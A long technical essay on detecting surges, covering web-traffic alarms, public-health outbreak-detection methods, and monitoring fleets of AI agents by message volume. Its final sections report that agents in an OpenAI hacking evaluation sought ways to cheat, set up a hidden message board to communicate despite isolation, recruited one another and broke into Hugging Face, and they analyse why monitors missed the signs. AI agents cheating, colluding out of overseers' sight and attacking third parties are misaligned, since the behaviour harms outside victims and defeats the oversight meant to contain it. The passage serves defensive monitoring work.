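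Precision and detection rate, calculated at the site's own base rate of attacks, show the operator what to expect. What counts as a good area under the curve of precision against detection rate also depends on the base rate, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to it. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the test cases are attacks, but it is very good when one in 1,000 is.

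### A test on the site's own history

The library can begin by replaying past surges whose causes it knows. The detector should process the logs in order, using a forecast built only from earlier data. Staff should keep each surge entirely in either the training data or the test data. If they split alternate minutes of one surge between the two, the detector will be tested on near-copies of its training data. They should also fix the threshold before the replay. Molnar and Sabodashko chose theirs on separate data and then froze it. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs fresh data for the next test.

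A year of logs may contain only three attacks. A detector that catches all three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, because at that rate it would catch all three about one time in 20. To get more test cases, staff can add simulated attacks of several sizes and speeds to real logs at many random times. Public-health departments use simulated outbreaks for the same reason.

The real history should keep its ordinary fluctuations, which Twitter's engineers smoothed away in their easier test. The simulated attacks should include the kinds that evade detectors. Li and colleagues, for example, removed up to 75% of each machine's requests and inserted random pauses. The test should also include pulsed floods, including the five-minute pulses that Ihle and colleagues cite.

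Adding counts together works only while the server keeps up. Once it slows down, readers leave or retry, so the true total differs from the sum. Anyone testing beyond that point has to send traffic to an isolated copy of the system.

The results should show both the delay and the number of false alarms. For the library's weekday daytime traffic, the tail fitted earlier to its one-minute counts predicts the following, if an attack makes traffic grow steadily from 600 requests a minute:

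| Threshold | False alarms a week | Delay if traffic doubles every 6 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 4 minutes | 22 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 1,436 | 0.3 | 8 minutes | 38 minutes | 151 minutes |

The higher threshold removes almost all the false alarms. It delays detection by only about three minutes for a fast attack, but by more than an hour for a slow one. A real test replaces these predictions with measurements and shows how much the results vary.

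The staff should measure delay from the first hostile request to the arrival of the text message. Published delays are often measured from a later point. Molnar and Sabodashko counted in whole minutes from the start of the attack's core, which leaves out the build-up. Nagy and colleagues point out that collecting traffic records every five minutes also adds an average delay of two and a half minutes before any detector sees them. They report that NetFlow, a common tool for collecting such records, becomes highly unreliable when a link is more than 70% full. Replaying complete stored logs won't reveal this problem.

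The next step is to run the detector silently on live traffic, so that it records its alarms but sends no texts and blocks nobody. This reveals problems such as missing logs and wrong clocks. The trial should include at least one expected crowd, such as an evening talk. It should also be long, because even twelve weeks without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of one every four weeks. The library can keep its old alarm in service during the trial.

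During the silent run, the staff investigate every alarm and also look for attacks that raised none. They can examine surges that the detector passed as harmless, a random sample of quiet hours, readers' complaints, server failures and warnings from the hosting company. Without that search, they would count every missed attack as a correct silence and overestimate the detection rate. The staff should also check what triggered the correct alarms. If the detector caught three floods only because all three came from the same hosting company, it will probably miss a flood from somewhere else.

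## How public health looks for rare outbreaks in seasonal data

Public-health departments were comparing disease counts with seasonal forecasts long before websites existed. Like web traffic, their data have yearly and weekly cycles, slow trends, and old surges that distort the baseline. Outbreaks are rare compared with the number of checks, so most alarms are false. The field is a useful comparison because its statisticians have tested their methods for decades, and because England has published the outcomes of alarms from its national system.

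### Counting illness before anyone has a diagnosis

Syndromic surveillance means watching early health data, such as symptoms and emergency visits, for outbreaks before laboratories confirm any diagnosis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the term only for data that make an outbreak probable enough to justify a response.

Starting so early is meant to gain time. Somebody with a stomach infection may stay at home, buy medicine, ring an advice line and see a doctor days before a laboratory identifies the microbe. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply caused an outbreak involving more than 400,000 people. The statistician Michael Stoto writes in *Syndromic Surveillance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) that sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew about the outbreak.

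England's national service collects four main kinds of record: calls to the NHS 111 advice line, daytime consultations with family doctors (GPs), GP consultations at night and weekends, and visits to emergency departments. Its software counts each group of symptoms by area and age band, so it checks more than 12,000 series a day, according to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019). Coverage is uneven. *Estimating the burden of heat illness in England* reports that during the 2013 heatwave the daytime GP system covered about 65% of English patients, while the emergency data came from only 35 departments.

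The series differ in their weekly patterns. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) report in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* that phone calls and out-of-hours consultations almost double at weekends, whereas daytime GP consultations stop at weekends and peak around Monday. The series can also classify the same illness differently, so a child with influenza may count as a fever on the phone line and as influenza-like illness at the GP's surgery.

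Waiting for laboratory results doesn't remove these problems, because laboratories often report only positive tests and not how many tests they ran. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, warn that a spike may therefore come from more testing rather than more disease.

### Serfling's winter without influenza

Influenza comes every winter, but its peak shifts and its severity varies, so an average of past winters is a poor forecast for any particular January. In 1963 Serfling got round this with a baseline that left influenza out. He wanted to estimate how many people the disease killed, using weekly counts of deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, give his formula, which with one yearly wave is

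expected(t) = μ + αt + β · sin(2πt/52) + γ · cos(2πt/52)

Here t is the week number, μ the general level and α the long-term trend. The last two terms produce a smooth wave that repeats every 52 weeks. Serfling fitted the curve to weeks without an epidemic, extended it through the epidemic weeks, and attributed the deaths above it to influenza.

Suppose a region averages 100 such deaths a week and the wave adds 30 at its winter peak. If 170 people die in the peak week, the formula attributes to influenza the 40 deaths above the 130 expected in any winter.

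Epidemiologists later set a threshold above the curve and raised an alarm when the data crossed it. An ordinary flu season crosses this threshold every year, which is useful for detecting when the season starts. Detecting only unusually bad seasons requires a baseline that includes the ordinary ones.

The result depends heavily on which weeks the analyst calls epidemic. Serfling picked them out by eye. Unkel and colleagues explain that leaving out past epidemics tends to make the baseline too low, which causes false alarms, while leaving them in makes it too high. Twitter's engineers met the second problem, contamination. A later web version of the method discards the highest 15% of past counts by default, which lowers the baseline even when the past contains no epidemic.

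The method can also attribute deaths to influenza when they only follow the same seasons. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, which covers US deaths from 1959 to 2016, notes that the method sometimes estimates a negative number of influenza deaths. It works best in temperate countries with one clear peak a year. In India influenza circulates all year round, and *Evaluation of data sources and approaches for estimation of influenza‐associated mortality* concludes that the method may not suit Indian data. Researchers still use it elsewhere. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* fitted a Serfling curve to 522 weeks of records from Ecuador and found 50 epidemic weeks, with about 77,000 more hospital discharges than the baseline predicted.

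### Thresholds from one week of data

Fitting a Serfling curve takes years of past data. When somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail in autumn 2001, health departments wanted monitoring they could start immediately. CDC offered them the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), whose three best-known methods are called C1, C2 and C3. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) describes all three.

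C1 compares today's count with the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − mean) / standard deviation

C1 raises an alarm when the result is above 3. C2 uses the same formula but leaves the two most recent days out of its baseline, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the threshold for detecting it.

Suppose an emergency department saw 12, 15, 11, 14, 13, 16 and 10 patients with fever on the seven baseline days. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the threshold is 13 + 3 × 2.16, or about 19.5, and 20 patients today would set off the alarm.

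Skipping the two days before today helps C2 detect illness that is building up. If those days brought 18 and 19 patients, C2's threshold stays at 19.5, and 21 patients today trigger an alarm. C1 includes both days in its seven-day baseline, which raises its mean to 14.4, its standard deviation to 3.4 and its threshold to about 24.7, so 21 patients do not trigger an alarm.

C3 adds up moderate excesses over three days. For today and each of the two days before, it takes the C2 value, subtracts 1 and counts any negative result as zero. It raises an alarm if the three results add up to more than 2. With a steady baseline like the one above, 17 patients give a C2 value of 1.85, so three such days in a row score 0.85 each, or about 2.6 in total. C3 therefore raises an alarm even though each day stayed below the threshold of 19.5 patients.

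Three standard deviations suggests a false alarm rate of 0.13%. That figure holds for a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation the analyst knows exactly. Seven days supply only rough estimates of both, and Allévius and Höhle calculate that the true rate on bell-curve data is 1.55%, or about one false alarm every nine weeks for each series. The correct threshold is

mean + q · (standard deviation) · √(1 + 1/7)

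where q comes from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve to allow for the small sample. To bring the false alarm rate down to 0.13%, the multiplier has to be about 5.2 instead of 3. The fever threshold would then be 24.3, and a department that saw 20 patients would hear nothing.

Small counts make false alarms even more likely. In an example from Allévius and Höhle, the seven past counts are two ones and five twos. Four or more cases then trigger an alarm, which happens by chance about 9.5% of the time. Many local series for uncommon symptoms have counts this low, as does the traffic to an obscure page on the library's website.

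The short baseline also ignores the day of the week. Its mean covers seven consecutive days, so each weekday counts equally, but the method compares a busy Monday with the average for the whole week.

### The same weeks in earlier years

In England and Wales, a national centre received far too many weekly infection reports from laboratories for staff to check by hand. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) describes a method for checking them automatically. The method became popular with European health agencies.

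The method accounts for seasonality by comparing each week with the same time of year in the past. To judge week 45, it takes weeks 42 to 48 from each of the past five years, which gives a baseline of 35 counts. It fits a trend to the logarithm of the expected count and assumes that the variance is the expected count times a dispersion factor φ. If cases were independent, φ would be 1, but it is usually larger because infections come in clusters, as when a family shares a meal. This is called overdispersion. The method then gives less weight to baseline weeks with surprisingly high counts, because they may contain past outbreaks, and fits the trend again.

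The threshold comes from a formula that allows for the lopsided distribution of small counts. If the uncertainty in the forecast is small enough to ignore, it is

threshold = forecast × [1 + (2/3) · z · √(φ / forecast)]^(3/2)

where z is 2.58 for a false alarm rate of 0.5%. With a forecast of 20 cases and φ = 1, the threshold is about 33. With φ = 2 it is about 38, so 35 cases would be an alarm in the first situation and an ordinary week in the second.

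Staff then need a way to compare a rare infection with a common one. The exceedance score puts both on one scale:

exceedance score = (count − forecast) / (threshold − forecast)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. For example, 45 cases with φ = 2 give a score of 25/18.3, or about 1.4. By 2012 the system was checking more than 3,300 organisms every week. Even if the false alarm rate were exactly 0.5%, there would be about 17 false alarms a week, so staff work down a list that the software ranks by score.

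In practice the false-alarm rate was higher than intended. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) attributed this partly to the small number of baseline weeks, but mainly to a rule that discounted too many past weeks as possible outbreaks. That rule reduced the weight of any week more than about one standard deviation above the fitted curve. If the data are normally distributed, that includes roughly one ordinary week in six. Discounting so many ordinary high weeks lowers both the forecast and the estimated spread, which makes the threshold too low.

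The revised method, often called Farrington Flexible, discounts a past week only if it exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, as about one ordinary week in 200 does. A week at four standard deviations counts for about a sixteenth as much as an ordinary week. The method also uses all the weeks of the past five years. It divides the year into a seven-week period around the current date and nine five-week periods, and estimates a seasonal level for each. It always fits a trend, because the earlier method included one only when it passed a significance test, which made the forecast jump from one week to the next. *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2013) reports far fewer alarms with good overall performance. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses this version, and *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily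 situational awareness and alert system* describes how its staff adapted it for daily COVID-19 alerts.

### Trials with artificial outbreaks

Researchers rarely know the true dates of all past outbreaks, so they test detection methods by adding artificial outbreaks to the data. Hutwagner and colleagues at CDC generated 56,000 six-year series of daily counts with holidays, weekday effects, seasons and trends. Most of the series had outbreaks of ten types, from one-day spikes to slow climbs. Fourteen years later, Noufaily and colleagues simulated 16 kinds of English series, 100 times each, and added outbreaks that lasted about three weeks. The methods they tested included RAMMIE, the regression that the English service runs on its daily counts, which accounts for the month, the day of the week and public holidays.

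| Method | Outbreaks detected, 2005 test | False alarm rate, 2005 test | False alarm rate, 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 60% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| C2 | 71% | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| C3 | 82.3% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
| Historical limits (five years of data) | 44% | 1.7% | not tested |
| Seasonal CUSUM (five years of data) | 82.5% | 11.3% | not tested |
| RAMMIE, with a trend | not tested | not tested | 4.7% |
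| Farrington Flexible | not tested | not tested | 1.9% |

The 2005 false alarm rates are for series without outbreaks. Hutwagner and colleagues concluded that a week of data worked as well as five years. That conclusion favored the agency that distributed the one-week methods, but the comparison with the seasonal CUSUM supports it, since C3 caught as many outbreaks with less than half the false alarms.

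The 2019 figures for C1, C2 and C3 look much worse, probably because of how the methods were tested. Noufaily and colleagues regarded these as weekly methods, so they ran them on seven-day moving totals. Neighbouring totals share six of their seven days. Even if the daily counts were independent, seven totals in a row would on average show less than two-thirds of the true spread, so the thresholds would be too low. C2 suffers more than C1 because its two-day gap gives the total more time to drift away from the baseline. The library would make the same mistake if it ran a short baseline on smoothed traffic.

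Farrington Flexible also ran on moving totals, which rise slowly and then stay high once they cross the threshold. As a result, it flagged the largest share of outbreak days but missed more outbreaks entirely than any other method, particularly small ones. RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks and typically raised its first alarm two to three days earlier, although it flagged fewer of the days that followed. RAMMIE is the better choice for early warning, while Farrington Flexible suits staff who want few false alarms.

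Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) used test data closer to real data in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. They split twenty years of weekly counts for each of more than 2,000 diseases into background and outbreaks. Then they shifted one part by twelve months and recombined the two, so that real outbreaks fell on real background at known dates. They found that two new algorithms performed about equally well and that both were better than the original.

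Stoto describes a blind test on records from five US metropolitan areas over 23 months. Experts identified 15 real outbreaks without revealing them to four research teams. With thresholds that allowed a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best program caught all eight respiratory outbreaks. Two teams typically detected them on the first day and the other two about three days later. The teams typically caught six of the seven stomach illness outbreaks. However, the experts had found the outbreaks in the same cities' data, so the test could not measure whether the programs missed outbreaks too faint to show up there.

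### From 67,505 alarms to 62 alerts

England's service raises about 100 alarms a day, fewer than one for every 120 series. Some alarms flag activity that is unusual for the time of year, and others flag a recent jump. Lake and colleagues obtained the full record of 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015.

An analyst first scores each alarm from 0 to 3 on how large the excess is, whether the alarm has repeated, whether several of the service's systems show the excess, and whether it runs against the national trend. If the total is high enough, or something else worries the analyst, a consultant epidemiologist joins the assessment. The epidemiologist considers whether the rise is out of season, whether it clusters in an unusual place or age group, and whether patients are more severely ill than usual. People therefore carry out both stages of testing that follow the alarm. Only about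 570 alarms, fewer than one in 100, have answers to the epidemiologist's questions.

The epidemiologist then chooses between no action, continued monitoring and an alert to public-health colleagues. The service recorded 62 alerts and 380 decisions to monitor. Alerts were 0.1% of alarms, or about one every two weeks. Counting the decisions to monitor as well gives a precision of only 0.65%. This is workable because the first check is quick and usually the only one needed.

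Alarms that led to an alert averaged 6.8 out of 12 in the first stage, compared with 5.0 for those that led to nothing, but a high score alone doesn't decide the outcome. The analysts also added events they had noticed themselves and the software had not flagged, which made up about 0.1% of the record.

Lake and colleagues tested whether software could learn the decisions. Their simplest program, a naive Bayes classifier, identified 32 of the 62 alerts. It caught 83% of the alerts and monitoring decisions combined, and 42% of the alarms it put in either group belonged there. But the program's input included whether the analyst had called in an epidemiologist, which was the most informative item in the record. The program therefore relied partly on human judgement, and its performance is weak evidence of how well software would do alone. Lake and colleagues propose it as an aid for training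 analysts. They also point out that the decisions do not prove what happened, because an alert records what the epidemiologist believed.

Stoto says that US health departments typically wait a day or two after an alarm to see whether the count stays high or another source shows the same increase. Investigators then talk to patients' doctors and may order laboratory tests. If a hospital expected 50 patients with flu symptoms and got 55, investigators can't tell which five are the extra ones, so they have to look into all 55.

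### Olympic Games and World Cups

At mass gatherings, health officials know a crowd is coming and worry about outbreaks or attacks. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a few months after the anthrax letters, a hospital team monitored an emergency department, outpatient clinics and a special clinic in the Olympic Village, according to Relias Media's *Syndromic Surveillance Picks up Terror ‘Signals’*. England built an emergency department system for London 2012 and developed its two-stage risk assessment to support surveillance of those Games, and both remained in use afterward.

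Scheduled events affect hospital visits as they do web traffic, but the added visitors alone change the forecast only modestly. If a city's hospitals normally see 40 people a day with stomach illness and the Games add 10% to the population, the forecast rises to 44. An alert threshold three standard deviations above the forecast rises from about 59 to 64, assuming cases are independent. Changes in behaviour can have a larger effect. Clinics may close or move, and visitors without a local doctor may go straight to an emergency department. For Paris in August 2024, the previous August was an uncertain guide because many residents leave the city that month, while the Games brought other people in.

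Detection also depends on where cases are counted. Stoto warns that extra cases at the hospital nearest a big event would disappear in the city's total, so cases there need to be tracked separately.

The 2026 football World Cup was played in 16 cities across Canada, Mexico and the United States. Each city had only a few match days from which to estimate how much a match normally raises case counts. Supporters moved on after games, so an infection caught at one stadium could have appeared as two or three extra cases in each of several places, under different health authorities. Allévius and Höhle consider automatic detection most valuable for dispersed outbreaks like this, because local doctors almost always notice a large cluster themselves.

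Missing an outbreak also does more harm during an event, when the people exposed are about to fly home, so investigators have reason to follow up weaker signals than they would in an ordinary week.

### Doubts about early warning

Arthur Reingold, an American epidemiologist, summed up the sceptics' case in the title of a 2003 article, "If Syndromic Surveillance is the Answer, What is the Question?" The US programmes had grown out of fear of biological attack. In *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, published that year, Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues wrote that agencies were testing methods to detect the earliest signs of an attack, but that nobody knew whether these were likely to work sooner than reports from alert clinicians.

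Part of Stoto's objection was the number of false alarms. If each of about 3,000 US counties ran a single system with a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, about three counties would have a false alarm every day on average. Real systems each watch ten or more data series, which would produce more false alarms if each series had that same rate.

Stoto also described a simulation based on flu symptoms at a typical city hospital. Nine extra patients over two days, three times the normal number of cases per day, had only about a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. When 18 extra patients arrived over nine days, the chance was no better than 50% by the ninth day. These figures apply outside the flu season. In winter the alarm threshold has to be higher, and an attack with flu-like symptoms would be even harder to detect. But if a great many people fell ill at once, doctors would notice without software.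 He concluded that the window between barely detectable and obvious outbreaks may be small.

The counts can also rise because people are frightened. In 2001, only five people in the Washington area were known to have become ill from the anthrax letters, but surveillance systems there raised alarms because crowds went to emergency rooms to ask whether they had been exposed. This was similar to a flash event on a website, because the visitors had genuine reasons to come but raised the count as a large attack would have.

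### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used an even less direct signal, web searches, to estimate the share of doctor's visits that involved flu-like illness. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance. The estimates came out one to two weeks before CDC's. Early reports put their accuracy at 97%.

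Among 50 million candidate queries, some will match a few winters of flu data for reasons unrelated to flu, for instance because people search for them every January. The model then fails when flu arrives outside its usual season. It missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in the United States, which began in spring. Google recalibrated it, but in the 2012–13 season it estimated far too much flu and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. One explanation is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Another is that people with similar symptoms from other illnesses made the same searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

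*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) considers Google Flu Trends' bad reputation "probably misplaced", noting that the most cited critique followed an anomalous season with much larger errors than before. That defense is fair for average years, but an epidemic monitor is most useful in unusual ones.

### Measuring size and giving reassurance

Defenders of syndromic surveillance have largely stopped arguing that it detects outbreaks before alert doctors do. Noufaily and colleagues say its purposes now include following events as they unfold and confirming that nothing has happened at a mass gathering. Stoto thought its best use might be to show when influenza had arrived in an area and how severe it was. A two-day delay hardly matters for that purpose, and a biased count can still show whether this week is worse than last, as long as the bias stays constant. England's service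 could estimate the health burden of the 2013 heatwave because it was already collecting data.

Stoto sets a stricter condition for reassurance, which is that a quiet monitor means something only if it would have raised an alarm for the kind of outbreak people fear. Suppose festival organisers think there is a 2% chance of an outbreak. If the monitor would catch one half the time and has a false alarm rate of 5%, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to about 1.1%. If it would catch 95% of them, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to 0.1%. A health department that announces "no unusual activity" should therefore know its detection rate for outbreaks of the relevant size.

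### What a traffic monitor can borrow

Several of these methods would work on the library's catalogue with little change. The staff could leave the newest readings out of the baseline, as C2 does, and discount only extreme past counts, since the old Farrington rule caused false alarms by discounting too many. They could rank unusual pages by exceedance score, so that a page with three visits an hour and one with 3,000 appear on the same list. Like an English analyst, they could first ask how large the excess is, whether it has repeated, whether other measurements show it, and whether it runs against the site's general trend. They could also use Enki and colleagues' method, extracting past surges from the logs and replaying them on other dates.

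Traffic monitoring cannot use the same timing as public health surveillance. Influenza spreads over days, so an epidemiologist can wait for the next day's count and still act. The library's surge doubled every six minutes, so the server would have failed before people could finish a two-stage review. Epidemiologists also know roughly how long a familiar infection takes to pass from one person to the next, whereas software can repeat a request after a second or an hour.

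Natural outbreaks do not adapt to avoid detection, for example by starting on a public holiday, when the threshold is high, or by growing just slowly enough to stay within the forecast. Detection rates from artificial outbreaks of fixed shapes are therefore a reasonable guide to natural disease. The same rates are too optimistic for attackers who can probe the threshold and change tactics, as they did at Read the Docs. They would also be too optimistic for a biological attack, because its planners could wait for the flu season.

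The largest difference is that a laboratory can confirm a case. When an alarm suggests a salmonella outbreak, investigators can test samples to learn whether the patients have the bacterium and whether they share a strain, regardless of the case count. Doctors don't test everybody, and Stoto notes that they rarely confirm influenza this way, but they can when the answer matters enough. No test of a web request reveals what its sender intended. The library's nearest equivalents are asking the operator of the sending network, or finding and fixing a fault in its own app and seeing the traffic fall.

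## Watching populations of AI agents by their volume of activity

An organisation that runs its own AI agents can often look up what set off their activity, whereas a website usually has to guess what set off the requests it receives. The organisation knows which jobs it started and can make its software record what prompted each action. It can count the messages that agents send one another, their tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database) and the new agents they start. It is looking for attacks and for cascades, which are runaway activity that passes from agent to agent.

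### What differs from web traffic

Suppose the county's libraries use 200 agents to correct catalogue records overnight. Together they start 200 records a minute. For each record, one agent messages another to propose a correction, and the second agent checks it and replies. Normal volume is 400 messages a minute, or two per agent.

The staff have little history to forecast from. The fleet started three weeks ago, and nine days ago the supplier replaced the AI model behind it, which may have changed how often the agents write. Volume also jumps whenever somebody starts a job. The median of past nights can't predict such a jump, but the schedule can:

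forecast = sum over all jobs of (agents in the job × messages per agent per minute)

The rate per agent still applies when the fleet grows, as long as the work and the model stay the same.

Agents that share a model also tend to react alike. If each of N agents has a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the total has a standard deviation of

σ · √(N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

Suppose each agent's volume has a standard deviation σ of two messages a minute. If the library's 200 agents behaved independently, their total would have a standard deviation of 28, and a threshold four standard deviations above the forecast of 400 would be 513. With a correlation of only 0.05 between agents, the standard deviation is 94 and the threshold is 774. A bigger fleet hardly helps, because the standard deviation is 23% of the average with 200 agents and 22% with 2,000. Human crowds also react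 together, but they don't all misread the same error message in the same way, as agents can.

The other difference is that links between messages let the staff calculate the branching ratio directly instead of estimating it. But when an agent reads a shared file and acts on it, there is no link unless the software also records what agents read.

### Messages triple at 02:00

At 02:00 one night, the count rises from 400 to 1,200 messages a minute, and it is still that high at 02:10. The staff first check whether the rise is real by looking at the supplier's usage meter, which would still show normal activity if a change to the logging software had recorded every message three times.

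Here is what they might find next if a batch job caused the surge, and if a cascade did:

| Check | Batch job | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | 400 extra agents from 02:00 | Nothing new |
| Records arriving per minute | 600 | 200 |
| Active agents | 600 | 200 |
| Messages per agent per minute | 2 | 6 |
| Different records per 1,000 messages | 500 | 167 |
| Branching ratio from recorded links | 0.5 | 0.83 |
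| Longest chain of messages | 2 | 31 |

The schedule explains the surge only if the job is the right size. Four hundred agents sending two messages each account for all 800 extra messages, while a job with 100 agents would leave 600 unexplained. Somebody may also have started a job by hand, so the staff should check who or what started each new agent. If other agents started them, the rise in the number of agents can be part of a cascade.

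Outside triggers include a publisher uploading a large file of new records, a change of model, and a fault in a tool that every agent uses. For example, a faulty database can make all 200 agents repeat their requests at once. This is runaway activity, like the phone app's repeats, and the remedy is to fix the database.

Message wording varies little in both a batch job and the cascade, so staff should count the distinct records that the messages are about. In the cascade, the agents have begun asking for further opinions on each correction, so the same records keep coming up.

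In the batch job, half the messages prompt one reply each and the other half prompt none, which gives a branching ratio of 0.5. In the cascade, 1,000 of the 1,200 messages each minute are responses to other messages, which gives a ratio of 0.83. If the agents sought further opinions slightly more often and the ratio reached 0.95, volume would settle at 4,000 messages a minute.

A high ratio doesn't prove a cascade. Suppose a coordinating agent starts 20 workers and each sends two reports. Other actions in the job triggered 60 of its 61 actions, a ratio of 0.98, but the job ends after three steps, as planned. A chain much longer than the plan allows is better evidence of a cascade.

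### How sure the staff can be

Suppose one surge in 20 is a cascade, and 90% of cascades but only 15% of other surges have neither a scheduled job nor an outside trigger. A surge with neither therefore has a 24% chance of being a cascade, up from 5%. If 95% of cascades and 2% of other surges contain chains of more than ten messages, also finding a chain of 31 raises that chance to 94%.

The 2% is the least reliable number in this estimate. Even if none of 50 earlier harmless surges had contained such a chain, the true share could be as high as 6%, which would lower the chance of a cascade to 83%. A three-week-old fleet won't have had 50 harmless surges, so its estimate of the share would be even less certain.

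The other rows of the table shouldn't raise the probability much further, because they mostly repeat the same fact. If 200 records arrive and 1,200 messages go out, each record leads to six messages on average, and the branching ratio must be 1 − 200/1,200, or 0.83. This overlap is still useful for checking whether any links are missing. If the ratio calculated from the links were only 0.6, more than a quarter of the links would be missing.

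Broadcasts make the ratio less certain. If only one message in 60 triggered replies, and each of those triggered 50, five minutes of data would narrow the ratio only to between about 0.67 and 1.0. The staff couldn't tell from that whether the activity would level off.

They can also stop giving the fleet new records and watch what happens, an experiment that a website can't run. Messages from the batch job stop almost at once. Messages from a cascade with a ratio of 0.83 halve about every 40 seconds if replies take ten seconds on average, and messages from a cascade with a ratio above 1 keep growing.

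Pausing the whole fleet is also cheap, because no readers are waiting for it. If a pause wastes £20 of work and a cascade left running until morning costs £500 in supplier fees, pausing saves money on average whenever the chance of a cascade is above 4%. The software should pause the fleet itself, since the staff are asleep at 02:00.

As with any surge that feeds itself, someone still has to check what the extra messages achieve, because agents will also message one another more when they find a real error affecting thousands of records.

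### The Hugging Face intrusion as a series of counts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measured hacking skill and contained some impossible tasks, and many agents looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed six days of the agents' activity at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found an improvised message board inside Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they exchanged over 70,000 messages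 and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

The hourly message rate peaked on 11 July, when the attack grew rapidly. But OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the peak reflects both new jobs and agents recruiting one another. A large share of the agents then stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which probably contributed to the uniform reaction, though they had also faced the same test and read the same messages. Links between agents also contributed. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

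The transcripts (records of each agent's reasoning and actions) didn't give times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. They think their data include a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A branching ratio calculated from such incomplete records would come out somewhat low.

### Warnings at OpenAI

At first there was very little activity to count. CyberScoop reports that on 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and that other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. An internal team saw this message board later that month. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using a message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't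 need to stop.

A week later, volume gave a clear signal when agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, which Willison (2026) dates to 4 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages during the repair, so somebody presumably knew they were there. Four days later, the agents had a new board.

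A threshold on the fleet's total activity probably wouldn't have revealed the activity on the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, and the launch was a large, legitimate burst of activity. The board's traffic averaged only about nine messages and files a minute.

A count of new entries in the part of Artifactory that held the board would have been far more likely to set off an alarm. A copy that OpenAI made on 20 July contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files, and Wijk and colleagues had the impression that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. If so, the total was at least 20 times what ordinary use would have produced. However, the published accounts don't show whether OpenAI counted these entries or what a normal day looked like, and the service had been rebuilt days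 earlier, so it had little history for comparison.

According to Willison, OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

### Warnings at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its software uses a large language model to sort security signals from the daily noise, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The alert did not come from a surge in volume. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it.

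Those two days suggest that the company underrated the signals, and its later technical timeline apparently supports this. According to noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of monitoring produced signals, but the alerts didn't get the high priority they should have had. The summary also says that the signals weren't correlated during the attack, which contradicts the company's disclosure. Both could be true if the software linked the signals but rated the result too low to call anybody out over a weekend. The company's remedy fits this reading, since a severe signal now pages somebody within minutes on any day.

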